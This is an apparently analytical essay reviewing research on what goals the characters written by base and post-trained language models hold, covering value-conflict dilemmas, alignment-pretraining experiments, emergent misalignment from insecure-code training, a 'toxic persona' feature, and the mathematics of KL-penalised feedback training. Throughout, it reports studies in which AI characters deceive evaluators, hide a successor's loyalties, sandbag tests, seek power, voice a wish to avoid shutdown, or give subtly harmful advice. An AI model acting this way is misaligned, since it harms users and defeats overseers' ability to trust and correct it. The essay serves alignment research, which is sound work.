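A character answering a questionnaire can claim to value everything. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead used dilemmas that force a choice between two values. In one, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses, and stopping to help means losing the record. The team wrote 36 scenarios from 12 pairs of opposed values, and GPT-4o turned each into five detailed versions. GPT-4o also rated how closely each answer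 resembled that of someone who lived by the value in question (from 1 to 6) and how favourable it was to that value (from −2 to +2).

The main study covers ten assistants, but a three-part appendix compares the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained to follow instructions.

In the first, the prompt assigned the model a role, such as an athlete focused on records or one who puts compassion first. The base model's answers followed the role for all ten values. This is consistent with the view that a base model writes whichever character the prompt suggests, and it shows that the ability doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

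In the second part, the model was asked to discuss critics' view that a certain value does harm. Both versions' answers were still favorable to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and unfavorable to power, but the base model's were less emphatic. Its average rating was +0.15 for universalism and −0.67 for power, compared with +0.58 and −1.35 after instruction tuning.

The third part has the most dramatic results. The prompt announced an emergency and demanded an immediate choice between two values. These are the changes in each value's priority, compared with the same dilemmas without the emergency:

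| Value | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The emergency prompt opens with a commander's urgent update and tells the reader that they alone have the power to act. A base model would continue this as a military thriller, a genre in which characters often take control. The results are therefore weak evidence that a base model's characters tend to grab power in crises generally, or that instruction tuning largely removes this tendency.

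The order of the options may matter even more. The prompt labels the choices A and B. Judging by the scenarios and value pairs printed in the paper, power, stimulation and hedonism were always A, while conformity and universalism were always B. All five of the base model's changes are in the direction that a bias toward answering A would produce. Other studies have found this bias in base models, sometimes strong enough to decide nearly every answer. Repeating the test with the options swapped would show how much of the +2.97 comes from their order.

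Zhang, Xiao and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and warn that one pair of models can't support general conclusions about pretraining or instruction tuning. They checked GPT-4o's ratings against human ratings only on answers from assistants, which are tidier than a base model's. The result about roles is the most believable of the three, because the role changed while the scenarios stayed the same, and the model wrote its answer freely.

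### Do characters mirror the training text?

Testing the common assumption that a base model's characters have the same goals, in the same proportions, as the people in its training text requires measuring three frequencies separately: how common a goal is among people in the world, among characters in the training text, and among characters in the model's output. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of people, 15% of characters in the text and 14% of the model's characters are seeking revenge. The model's characters would then closely match those in the text, but revenge would be seven times as common a goal among them as among real people.

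The surveys compare the model's output with the public's answers but don't measure the text the model learned from, so they can't show whether a difference comes from the text or the model. The total variation distance between the public and the output can't exceed the distance between the public and the text plus the distance between the text and the output. In the interview study, the base models' distance from the public was about 0.26, so the other two distances must add up to at least 0.26. All of it could come from the text, if people who write about the economy differ that much from Pew's respondents, and the model might then reproduce its text perfectly. Or the text might match the public and the model might distort it.

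Asking a model "What share of people want power above all?" tests what it knows about the world, not how often its characters want power. A model can know how common something is and still write it at a different rate. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the Olmo 3 32B assistant had an average error of 0.185, compared with 0.427 when it played participants. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.142 when asked for the percentages. Jang and colleagues found that asking once for the percentages gave less than half the error of simulating people one at a time. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same gap between the percentages a model states and the probabilities it gives to answers, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world frequencies and found that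 the instruction-tuned models did at least as well as their base versions.

The best evidence that base models mirror human writing comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that base models predict real people's replies in conversation almost as well as their own. A model that had learned the true distribution should pass this test, because the human replies and its own would be draws from the same distribution. But a model with the wrong mix of goals could pass it too. Suppose that 10% of characters in the text seek power over others and only 5% of the model's characters do (again invented). The average loss in log-probability for a story is

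0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.02

Over a 200-token story, this comes to 0.0001 per token, which is far too small to notice. The model could halve the number of power-hungry characters without noticeably affecting the result.

A proper test would have to count goals in the text itself:

1. Take passages about characters from the same sources as the training data, but leave out any that the model trained on, so that it can't recite them.
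2. Cut each passage after a fixed length, say 100 words.
3. Have the base model continue each opening several times, at temperature 1.
4. Ask coders to label the character's goal in the real continuation and in the model's, without telling them which is which.
5. Compare the shares of each goal, using the same weights for the openings in both sets.

Each opening has only one real continuation, so the test needs many openings. With 1,000 independent openings, the margin of error for a goal that appears in 10% of the real continuations is about 1.9 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a model that produces the goal half as often.

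None of these studies has made such a comparison. Šekrst counted a chatbot phrase in the training data of two model families, but this comparison would be harder than a text search because someone has to read a story to find out what its characters want. It would best start with models whose training data is published, such as Olmo 3. A sample of that data would need to give extra weight to documents that the developers repeated during training.

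Comparing the model's stories with published novels would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret. Novels aren't typical of the training text. Newer base models may also have been trained on other models' output, which is why *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it. If a new base model's characters were kinder than those in novels, the model might be making characters kinder than those in its training text, or it might be accurately reflecting chatbot-written stories in that text.

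## What AI characters have been found to do

Researchers can use surveys to compare a model's human characters with real people. They have no such comparison for AI characters, because many of the AIs in a model's training text are imaginary. In fiction, computers often turn on the people who built them. Articles about AI safety describe in detail how a future system might lie to its developers or stop them from switching it off. Newer training data also include conversations with real chatbots, in which the AI usually tries to help. Any of these sources could shape a character labelled an AI, so its goals may differ from those of a human character in the same situation.

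*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of this text there is. A keyword filter run over a large collection of web text flagged 9.3% of the data. Most of the flagged documents mentioned an AI, a robot or a similar entity along with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter was deliberately broad. One document it flagged was a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course, but also includes the guest's speculation about genocide between intelligent species. The share of web text about dangerous AIs is therefore probably well below 9.3%.

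When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues argue that nothing in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal, so it probably comes from stories about AI takeover.

That is a good argument about where the goal comes from, but it is only indirect evidence about base models, because Claude Opus 4 is a post-trained assistant. The opening line had also already given the character a secret goal, so the completion is evidence about which secret goal an AI is likely to have, not how often AIs have one. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's AI characters had a secret goal, and half of those wanted paperclips. Only 1 in 2,000 characters would want paperclips, but half would if the text began with the researchers' opening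 line. The post also mentions that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make more paperclips. This is closer to evidence about base models, since those assistants have had less post-training.

### Changing what a model reads about AIs

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported an early, large set of tests for worrying goals. Larger models expressed a stronger desire to gain resources and preserve their goals, and models with more RLHF expressed a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. The models are long out of date, and the study compared model sizes and amounts of RLHF, so it couldn't show whether the text the models were trained on was responsible.

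Tice and colleagues tested this directly by training models from scratch on different text. They were interested in what they call the alignment prior, which is how likely a base model is to produce each kind of aligned or misaligned behaviour when a prompt has it play a given character. Here the character was an AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four mixtures:

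- The unfiltered mixture had whatever the web says about AIs.
- The filtered mixture left out the flagged documents and repeated some of the others to make up the length.
- The third was the unfiltered mixture plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the tokens.
- The fourth was the unfiltered mixture plus a similar amount about AIs that behave well under pressure.

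Claude Opus 4.5 read texts on AI safety and wrote 4,174 questions to test the models, each with one aligned and one misaligned act. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or to the AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Other questions deal with deception, flattery, deliberately poor performance on tests, and the pursuit of power. The model was told that it was an AI and asked for the letter of one option. Each question appeared in four wordings with the options in both orders, for a total of eight formats.

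Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 came from a textbook. For each article question, the researchers generated on average about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes the good or the bad choice. They generated none for the textbook questions. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
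| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents come close to answering the article questions, so the fall from 45% to 9% on those questions is less impressive than it looks. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, although the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping topics.

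Other kinds of positive text worked much less well. In one experiment, the researchers added fiction with likeable AIs during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, loyal AI companion. Models trained on these stories chose the misaligned act much more often than models trained on the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that too much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply the example of a loyal friend to a decision about its successor. In either case, a goal that is common among the AIs in a model's training text may have little effect on AI characters in very different situations.

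The filtered model's result is harder to interpret. It chose the misaligned act less often than the unfiltered model, which fits the idea that negative portrayals of AI on the web make models behave worse. But the filter removed neutral and technical writing about AI along with the frightening stories, as well as documents that had little to do with AI, so the difference could come from any of these. The researchers also trained each mixture only once, so some of the difference between models is due to chance, which matters more for a gap of 6 points than for one of 36.

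### What chance would look like

With two options in balanced order, a model that ignored what the options said would choose the misaligned act 50% of the time. So the unfiltered model's 45% might mean that its AI characters behave badly nearly half the time, or that the model mostly failed to respond to the content of the question. A simple formula separates the two:

misaligned rate = r × m + (1 − r) / 2

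Here r is the share of questions on which the model's answer depends on the acts described, and m is the share of those on which it chooses the misaligned act. On the rest, the answer depends on the letter or order of the options, or on chance, and balancing the order makes the average rate of misaligned choices one half. If r is 1, a rate of 45% means that the model chooses the misaligned act 45% of the time. If r is only 0.1, the model could get the same rate without ever choosing the misaligned act on the questions where its answer depends on the acts.

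The average alone can't show which is right, but it sets a minimum for r. In the unfiltered model, the acts must determine at least 10% of the answers to the article questions. The minimum is 38% in the filtered model and 82% in the model with added alignment documents, so that last model clearly responds to the content of the options.

The acts could have almost no effect on the model with added misalignment documents, since its rate of 51% is within a point of 50%. The unfiltered model probably leans slightly towards the aligned acts, because its rate is 5.3 points below 50%, with a standard error of about 2 points across formats. Adding stories about badly behaved AIs throughout training seems to have removed that lean, and there is no sign that it produced a preference for misaligned acts.

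The paper's appendices partly address this objection. The researchers had trained all the models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, so the order of the options mattered much less than in other tests of base models. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. However, the unfiltered model had the strongest order bias, so indifference remains a plausible explanation for that model's result, where it matters most.

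The strongest evidence against indifference comes from adding the misalignment documents only in a final stage of training, after midtraining. The resulting base model chose the misaligned act on 74% of article questions and 68% of textbook questions, rates too far above 50% to come from indifference. A base model's AI characters can therefore tend to choose misaligned acts, even though the unfiltered model's result doesn't show such a tendency.

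Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so other researchers could also check whether a model picks the same act when the options swap places. Its choices would never change if the acts decided every answer, but should change on nearly half of the questions or more if the acts decided only a tenth of its answers.

They also tested whether the questions measure what they should. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned act less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore easily tell the two acts apart, though a much smaller one may find it harder. But if the approved answer is easy to spot, an aligned choice may partly reflect what an examiner would mark as right, since a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions had taught the models to supply correct answers. The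 74% result suggests this isn't the full explanation, because an examiner wouldn't normally mark deception as correct.

Even a clear preference for the misaligned act would not show a character pursuing a goal. The situation ends once the model writes one letter, so the test doesn't show whether the AI that chose to hide its successor's loyalties would go on to build the successor, lie to an evaluator, or change its mind. The researchers acknowledge that they measure propensities and not execution, since models of this size can't carry out long tasks. They also wrote the misaligned acts to be useful for many different purposes, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so the choice doesn't reveal the AI's ultimate goal.

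Stories would come closer to showing this. A researcher could remove the options from the successor question, rewrite it as the opening of a story about an AI, and count how often the AI takes each action in the base models' continuations. If the four models differed in the same direction, that would be much stronger evidence that training text changes AI characters' goals.

### What remained after post-training

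Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. These are the results for the article questions with no description of the assistant in the prompt. "Final stage" means after midtraining:

| Documents added | When | Base | Post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, unfiltered | | 45% | 35% |
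| None, filtered | | 31% | 31% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misalignment | Final stage only | 74% | 46% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Alignment | Final stage only | 1% | 15% |

All three models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did better than the unfiltered model, but their lead shrank. It fell from 36 to 22 points for the model whose training included the documents throughout, and by more than half for the other two. The lead shrank partly because these models' own rates rose during post-training. The researchers attribute this rise to the safety examples used in that stage, which teach a model to refuse dangerous or offensive requests and have little to do with deception or the pursuit of power. In a separate test, the finished models' rates stayed roughly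 the same after training on another 730 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

Surprisingly, the model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned act less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did, by 27% to 35%. This held under every description of the assistant that the researchers tried. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, as other work has found with toxic text. But this model's misaligned choices had already fallen sharply before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. The researchers couldn't find a fault in the setup that would explain the drop. Without a second run of the same mixture, it is hard to know whether this would happen again.

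*The Persona Selection Model* cites the study as showing that more descriptions of malign AIs lead to a worse-behaved assistant, but this was true only of models given the documents late in training. The late documents also had a larger effect on the base models, even though there were about a tenth as many of them. These results are a problem for any argument based on frequency alone, such as the one in *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*. How likely a character is to have a trait seems to depend on when the trait appeared in the training data as well as how often.

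Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the post-trained unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. Adding it changed the filtered model's rates by only about one percentage point. This fits the hypothesis that ordinary web text taught the unfiltered model that AIs tend to behave badly.

The label does not always have this effect. In the finished assistant version of Llama 2 7B, the same sentence lowered the rate from 44% to 30%, and in OLMo 2 7B it lowered the rate from 17% to 13%. Post-training may have taught these models that AI assistants behave well.

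### Writing a character into the training text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a different way to change what a model learns about its future assistant. The researchers wrote a constitution, or set of principles, and had another model write short first-person comments judging about 10% of the training documents by it. Half the commented text was harmful and half was harmless. Each comment followed a special marker that was later used to introduce the assistant's replies. The future assistant's opinions therefore appeared throughout the model's training text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of that text.

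The researchers trained models of two sizes, gave them all the same post-training, and tested them on two-option dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model with comments chose the risky act less often than an ordinary model, by about 2 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The larger model with comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the ordinary one ranked learning and creativity highest.

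It is too early to treat this as a general effect of model size, because the researchers compared only two sizes and the larger model was also trained on more text. They also measured the finished assistants, not the base models, so the results don't show how often a base model's AI characters would make the same choices.

They do suggest that a base model can contain a character that post-training fails to select. The comments improved the model's choices in the dilemmas when the sample replies used in post-training were written in the same character's voice, but most of the benefit disappeared with the original replies from public datasets. In another test, the researchers removed every sample reply that cited certain articles of the constitution. The finished model still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them, so the finished model must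 have been using something learned in pretraining.

Adding the comments only during midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues found that adding alignment documents late in training worked well. The most likely reason for the difference is that the alignment documents described situations much like those in their test. A model may be able to learn late in training what an AI does in a familiar situation, but need much longer to learn values it can apply to unfamiliar ones. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models, texts and tests.

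### What an assistant takes from human characters

Stories about AIs may not be the main influence on an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of character an assistant most resembles inside the network. They had assistant models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the ordinary assistant's activity to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

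They then took this direction from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the corresponding base models. They prompted characters to describe themselves with openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. As they steered harder towards the assistant, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters, and that its association with being an AI comes later, in post-training.

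The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. A base model will usually continue "My job is to" in the voice of a human, just as Šekrst's base models almost never produced an AI speaker in reply to a bare question, so the openings gave an association with AIs little chance to appear. A fairer test would use openings that could equally well introduce a person or a machine. The steering results also concern occupations and personality traits, which hardly constrain a character's goals.

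*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows more directly that human characters can affect an AI character. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, a finished assistant, to write 6,000 short stories about one person asking another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking advice insults the helper, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. None of the characters was an AI. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where a simulated user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate after an insult was below 1%.

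Another experiment tested something closer to a character's own wants. Researchers trained the assistant Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper's body language suggests they like or dislike spreadsheet work, though the helper never mentions this and always gives good advice. They then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. The training also shifted its choice between logic puzzles and recommending comforting films or books, neither of which appeared in the stories, so the assistant had picked up something broader than a habit of speech.

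Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones. As a quirk, one group started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the other started talking about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the subjects between the groups, which ruled out that one subject was simply easier to learn.

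The effect largely held when the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the same stories. They prompted the base model with sample dialogues to write a helpful or a dismissive character, and each tended to show the quirk of the story characters it resembled. This result matters for the prior over goals because it doesn't depend on an existing assistant. A base model seems to learn what helpful people do and apply it to any helpful character it writes.

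*Story Imprinting* suggests that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about a human helper who talks about bees is evidence about that helper, and it isn't obvious why it should change what the network predicts about an AI called the Assistant. The results could still fit the model if the network learns something about helpful characters in general and treats the Assistant as one of them. The characters relevant to predicting an assistant's goals would then include people who resemble it as well as AIs.

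Resemblance can also depend on small details. In a further experiment with GPT-4.1, the assistant picked up the quirks of helpers with mugs or diplomas from famous universities such as Yale about 50% of the time, compared with about 22% for otherwise identical helpers whose mugs or diplomas came from less famous universities. A researcher choosing prompts could easily miss a feature like that. It would be safer to measure goals separately for AIs, human professionals and other helpers, and to weight each group based on tests of which ones an assistant resembles.

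## Measuring by training on feedback

The harder test in *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* uses training instead of prompting. A researcher makes several copies of one base model, trains each on feedback consistent with a different value, and looks at which values the copies end up with. The researcher also compares how much training each value takes. If a small reward is enough to fill a model's stories with caring characters, but filling them with power-hungry characters takes a much larger one, the base model probably gave caring characters more probability before the training.

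### What to reward

The simplest design rewards a goal directly. One copy of the model might get a reward of 1 for every story in which Ines, who inherited the ferry company, pursues power over others, and 0 for all other stories. Other copies get the same reward for care or self-advancement, and the researcher compares how easily each goal becomes dominant. Someone has to label the goal in every training story, so the model also learns from any mistakes in the labels.

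The alternative is to reward a behaviour that several goals would produce. Suppose the feedback favours every story in which Ines keeps all eleven employees. She might care about them, want people to depend on her, or have worked out that redundancy pay would ruin her. All three motives would earn the same feedback, so the researcher tests the trained model on new story openings where they would lead to different behaviour, such as one in which a rival offers the employees better jobs. An Ines who cares about them will wish them luck, while one who wants power over them will threaten to sue. Developers train assistants in much this way, because they can rate a reply but can't see which goal produced it.

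### The optimum under a KL penalty

For feedback training with a KL penalty, we can work out exactly what an ideal training run would produce. Let P₀(y) be the base model's probability for a completion y, P(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward, and b the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

Σ P(y) r(y) − b Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures how far the model has moved from its starting distribution. To find the best P, define

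P*(y) = P₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of P₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) over all completions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = b ln(P*(y)/P₀(y)) + b ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, P₀ cancels and leaves

b ln Z − b Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / P*(y))

Training can't change the first term. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between P and P*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best possible result is P*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for AI agents. Some papers write e^(b·r) instead, where b is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger b means a weaker penalty.

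In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' theorem. P₀ is the prior, e^(r/b) is the evidence from the feedback, and P* is the posterior, which is the prior updated on that evidence. The network may not be able to represent P* exactly, so training moves the network toward the closest distribution it can represent. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the completions with the highest reward, regardless of how likely the prior made them.

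*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that, with the penalty, two completions that earn the same reward keep their original probability ratio. If the base model was three times as likely to write one as the other, the ideal trained model is too. This makes it possible to work back from a trained model to the prior.

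### From completions to goals

If the reward depends only on the character's goal, every story with goal g has its probability multiplied by the same number. Adding up those stories gives the same formula for goals:

P*(g) = P₀(g) e^(r(g)/b) / Z

Take the invented prior of 60% care for others, 30% self-advancement and 10% power over others, and reward only power:

| Training | Care for others | Self-advancement | Power over others |
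| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reward 0.90, b = 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Reward 1, b = 0.5 | 36.6% | 18.3% | 45.1% |
| Reward 1, b = 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

In the third row, the reward multiplies the weight of power by e², or 7.39. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.739, and dividing each by their total, 1.639, gives the shares. Dividing power's 45.1% share by 7.39 gives 6.1%. The three shares then add up to 61%, and rescaling them to total 100% recovers the prior of 60, 30 and 10%.

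The same steps work in principle for the last row, but they are impractical because a sample of 1,000 stories would contain on average only 0.4 with either of the other goals. The researcher would usually see only power and could not estimate the ratio of care to self-advancement. A moderate reward is much more informative. With 1,000 independent stories from the third row, the standard error on the recovered 10% is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for counting stories from the base model. The estimate improves because the rare goal is sampled more often and the researcher then corrects for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

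The second row gives a way to measure how much feedback a goal needs, using the reward that would make it as likely as care. For power, this reward is b ln(0.6/0.1), which is 0.5 ln 6, or about 0.90. For self-advancement, it is only 0.5 ln 2, or 0.35. The required reward grows slowly as a goal gets rarer. A tree maximiser with a prior of one in ten million is a million times rarer than a character who wants power, but it would need a reward of only about 7.8. A low prior is therefore weaker protection than it sounds if the feedback consistently favours the rare goal.

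The penalty applies to each opening separately, so researchers have to invert the formula for each opening before averaging. Suppose power has a share of 1% after one opening and 19% after another, an average of 10%. The reward in the third row raises these to 7% and 63%, an average of 35%. Inverting that average gives a prior of 6.8%, while inverting each share first and then averaging gives the correct 10%.

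If stories with the same goal can earn different rewards, the multiplier is an average over those stories in the base model:

P*(g) ∝ P₀(g) × E[e^(r(y)/b) | g]

Goals with variable rewards have an advantage because the average of the exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average. At b = 0.5, a goal whose stories all earn 0.5 gets a multiplier of 2.7, while one whose stories earn 0 or 1 equally often gets 4.2, although the average reward is the same. At b = 0.1, the second multiplier is 74 times the first.

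Rewarding a shared behaviour is an example of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ines keeps the crew in 90% of the base model's stories about care, 30% of those about self-advancement and 60% of those about power. With a reward of 1 for keeping them and b = 0.5, the shares become 75%, 16% and 9%. As the penalty approaches zero, they approach 78%, 13% and 9%, which is the prior conditioned on her keeping the crew. Strong training therefore doesn't erase the prior, although it does when the reward is for power itself. The researcher can recover the prior by dividing these last three shares by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%.

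### How real training departs from the formula

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty and rarely train until the model stops changing. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. If training has no explicit penalty or stops early, the researcher doesn't know the right value of r/b. Suppose r/b should have been 2, but training stopped when power had reached 33%, the share expected at an r/b of 1.5. Calculating the prior with an r/b of 2 would then give 6.3% instead of 10%.

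To check for this error, the researcher could train another copy as a control to write stories in which it rains, since rain is easy to count in the base model's output. If the formula recovers the known share of stories with rain, the assumed r/b is about right for that training run. Rain may be easier to learn than a goal, so the researcher should also test something more abstract, such as stories that end in an apology.

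Errors in the reward are harder to detect. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, people comparing texts agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, so a reward model trained on such choices has no single standard to learn. Reward models are also usually built from language models, so they may have biases. These biases matter more when the penalty is weak. If a reward model scores stories about power 0.2 points too high, perhaps because they contain more dialogue, then at b = 0.1 this multiplies their weight by e², as much as the reward of 1 did at b = 0.5.

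How easily a goal takes over also depends on how the model is trained. Reinforcement learning can only reward stories that the model writes, so it might never reward a goal as rare as the tree maximiser's, whatever the formula implies. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of actions, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both groups, but self-distillation kept only the one that the starting model slightly favoured, however strong the penalty was. A researcher who applied the formula to that result would wrongly conclude that the starting model had almost never chosen the other group.

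### Emergent misalignment

The formula covers only the openings used in training, so it doesn't predict what the model will do with new ones. If Ines keeps her crew in every training story, the model could learn something about Ines, about employers, or only about ferries. Testing on new situations can reveal a character's goal only if the model learns something general from the training examples.

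The best evidence that it often does comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model's bad behaviour spread from this narrow task to unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. General questions help to distinguish a careless programmer from a malicious one, because a careless programmer has no reason to praise dictators. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

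Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code but reworded the requests as coming from a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, secretly adding a vulnerability suggests that the Assistant is malicious, whereas adding one on request suggests only that it follows instructions. Developers can reword requests in the same way, a technique called inoculation prompting, to train on flawed answers without making the model's behavior worse overall.

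The original experiment trained the model on sample answers, without rewards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came closer to the feedback test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these experiments. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

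Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Training on sample answers made these models about as misaligned as the ordinary versions, but reinforcement learning made them substantially more misaligned than the ordinary versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own outputs. If so, the result of a feedback test should depend more on the prior than the result of training on fixed examples does.

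Helpful-only models are still post-trained assistants, and there is little evidence about base models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Betley and colleagues later found signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model, but gives no rate. Without more experiments on pretrained models, results on emergent misalignment mostly show what narrow training does to a distribution that post-training has already changed.

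The rates also vary widely between studies. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost perfectly coherent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both in families with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, including the more recent Qwen3.5. These studies used different data and tests, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that applying a different judge or threshold to the same answers changes the rates substantially. It is therefore safer to compare a trained model with a control from the same study than to compare rates across studies.

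### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained it on activity from pretraining text, then took these steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after training on bad answers.
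2. They took the 1,000 features from among those that had increased the most.
3. They strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned models, to see whether the answers changed.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several others concerned sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns such characters in pretraining and that narrow training then strengthens them because they make the bad answers more probable. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

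In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that villains are common among a base model's characters, because a feature can have a strong effect when strengthened and still be active in very few stories.

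Nadaf's experiments illustrate another difficulty. He took an assistant version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and extracted the internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one saying the same words. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the assistant without that training produced rates of up to 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, which left it with nothing to generalise, so the result doesn't prove that the broad behaviour in particular depends on a character.

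### Explanations without a prior over characters

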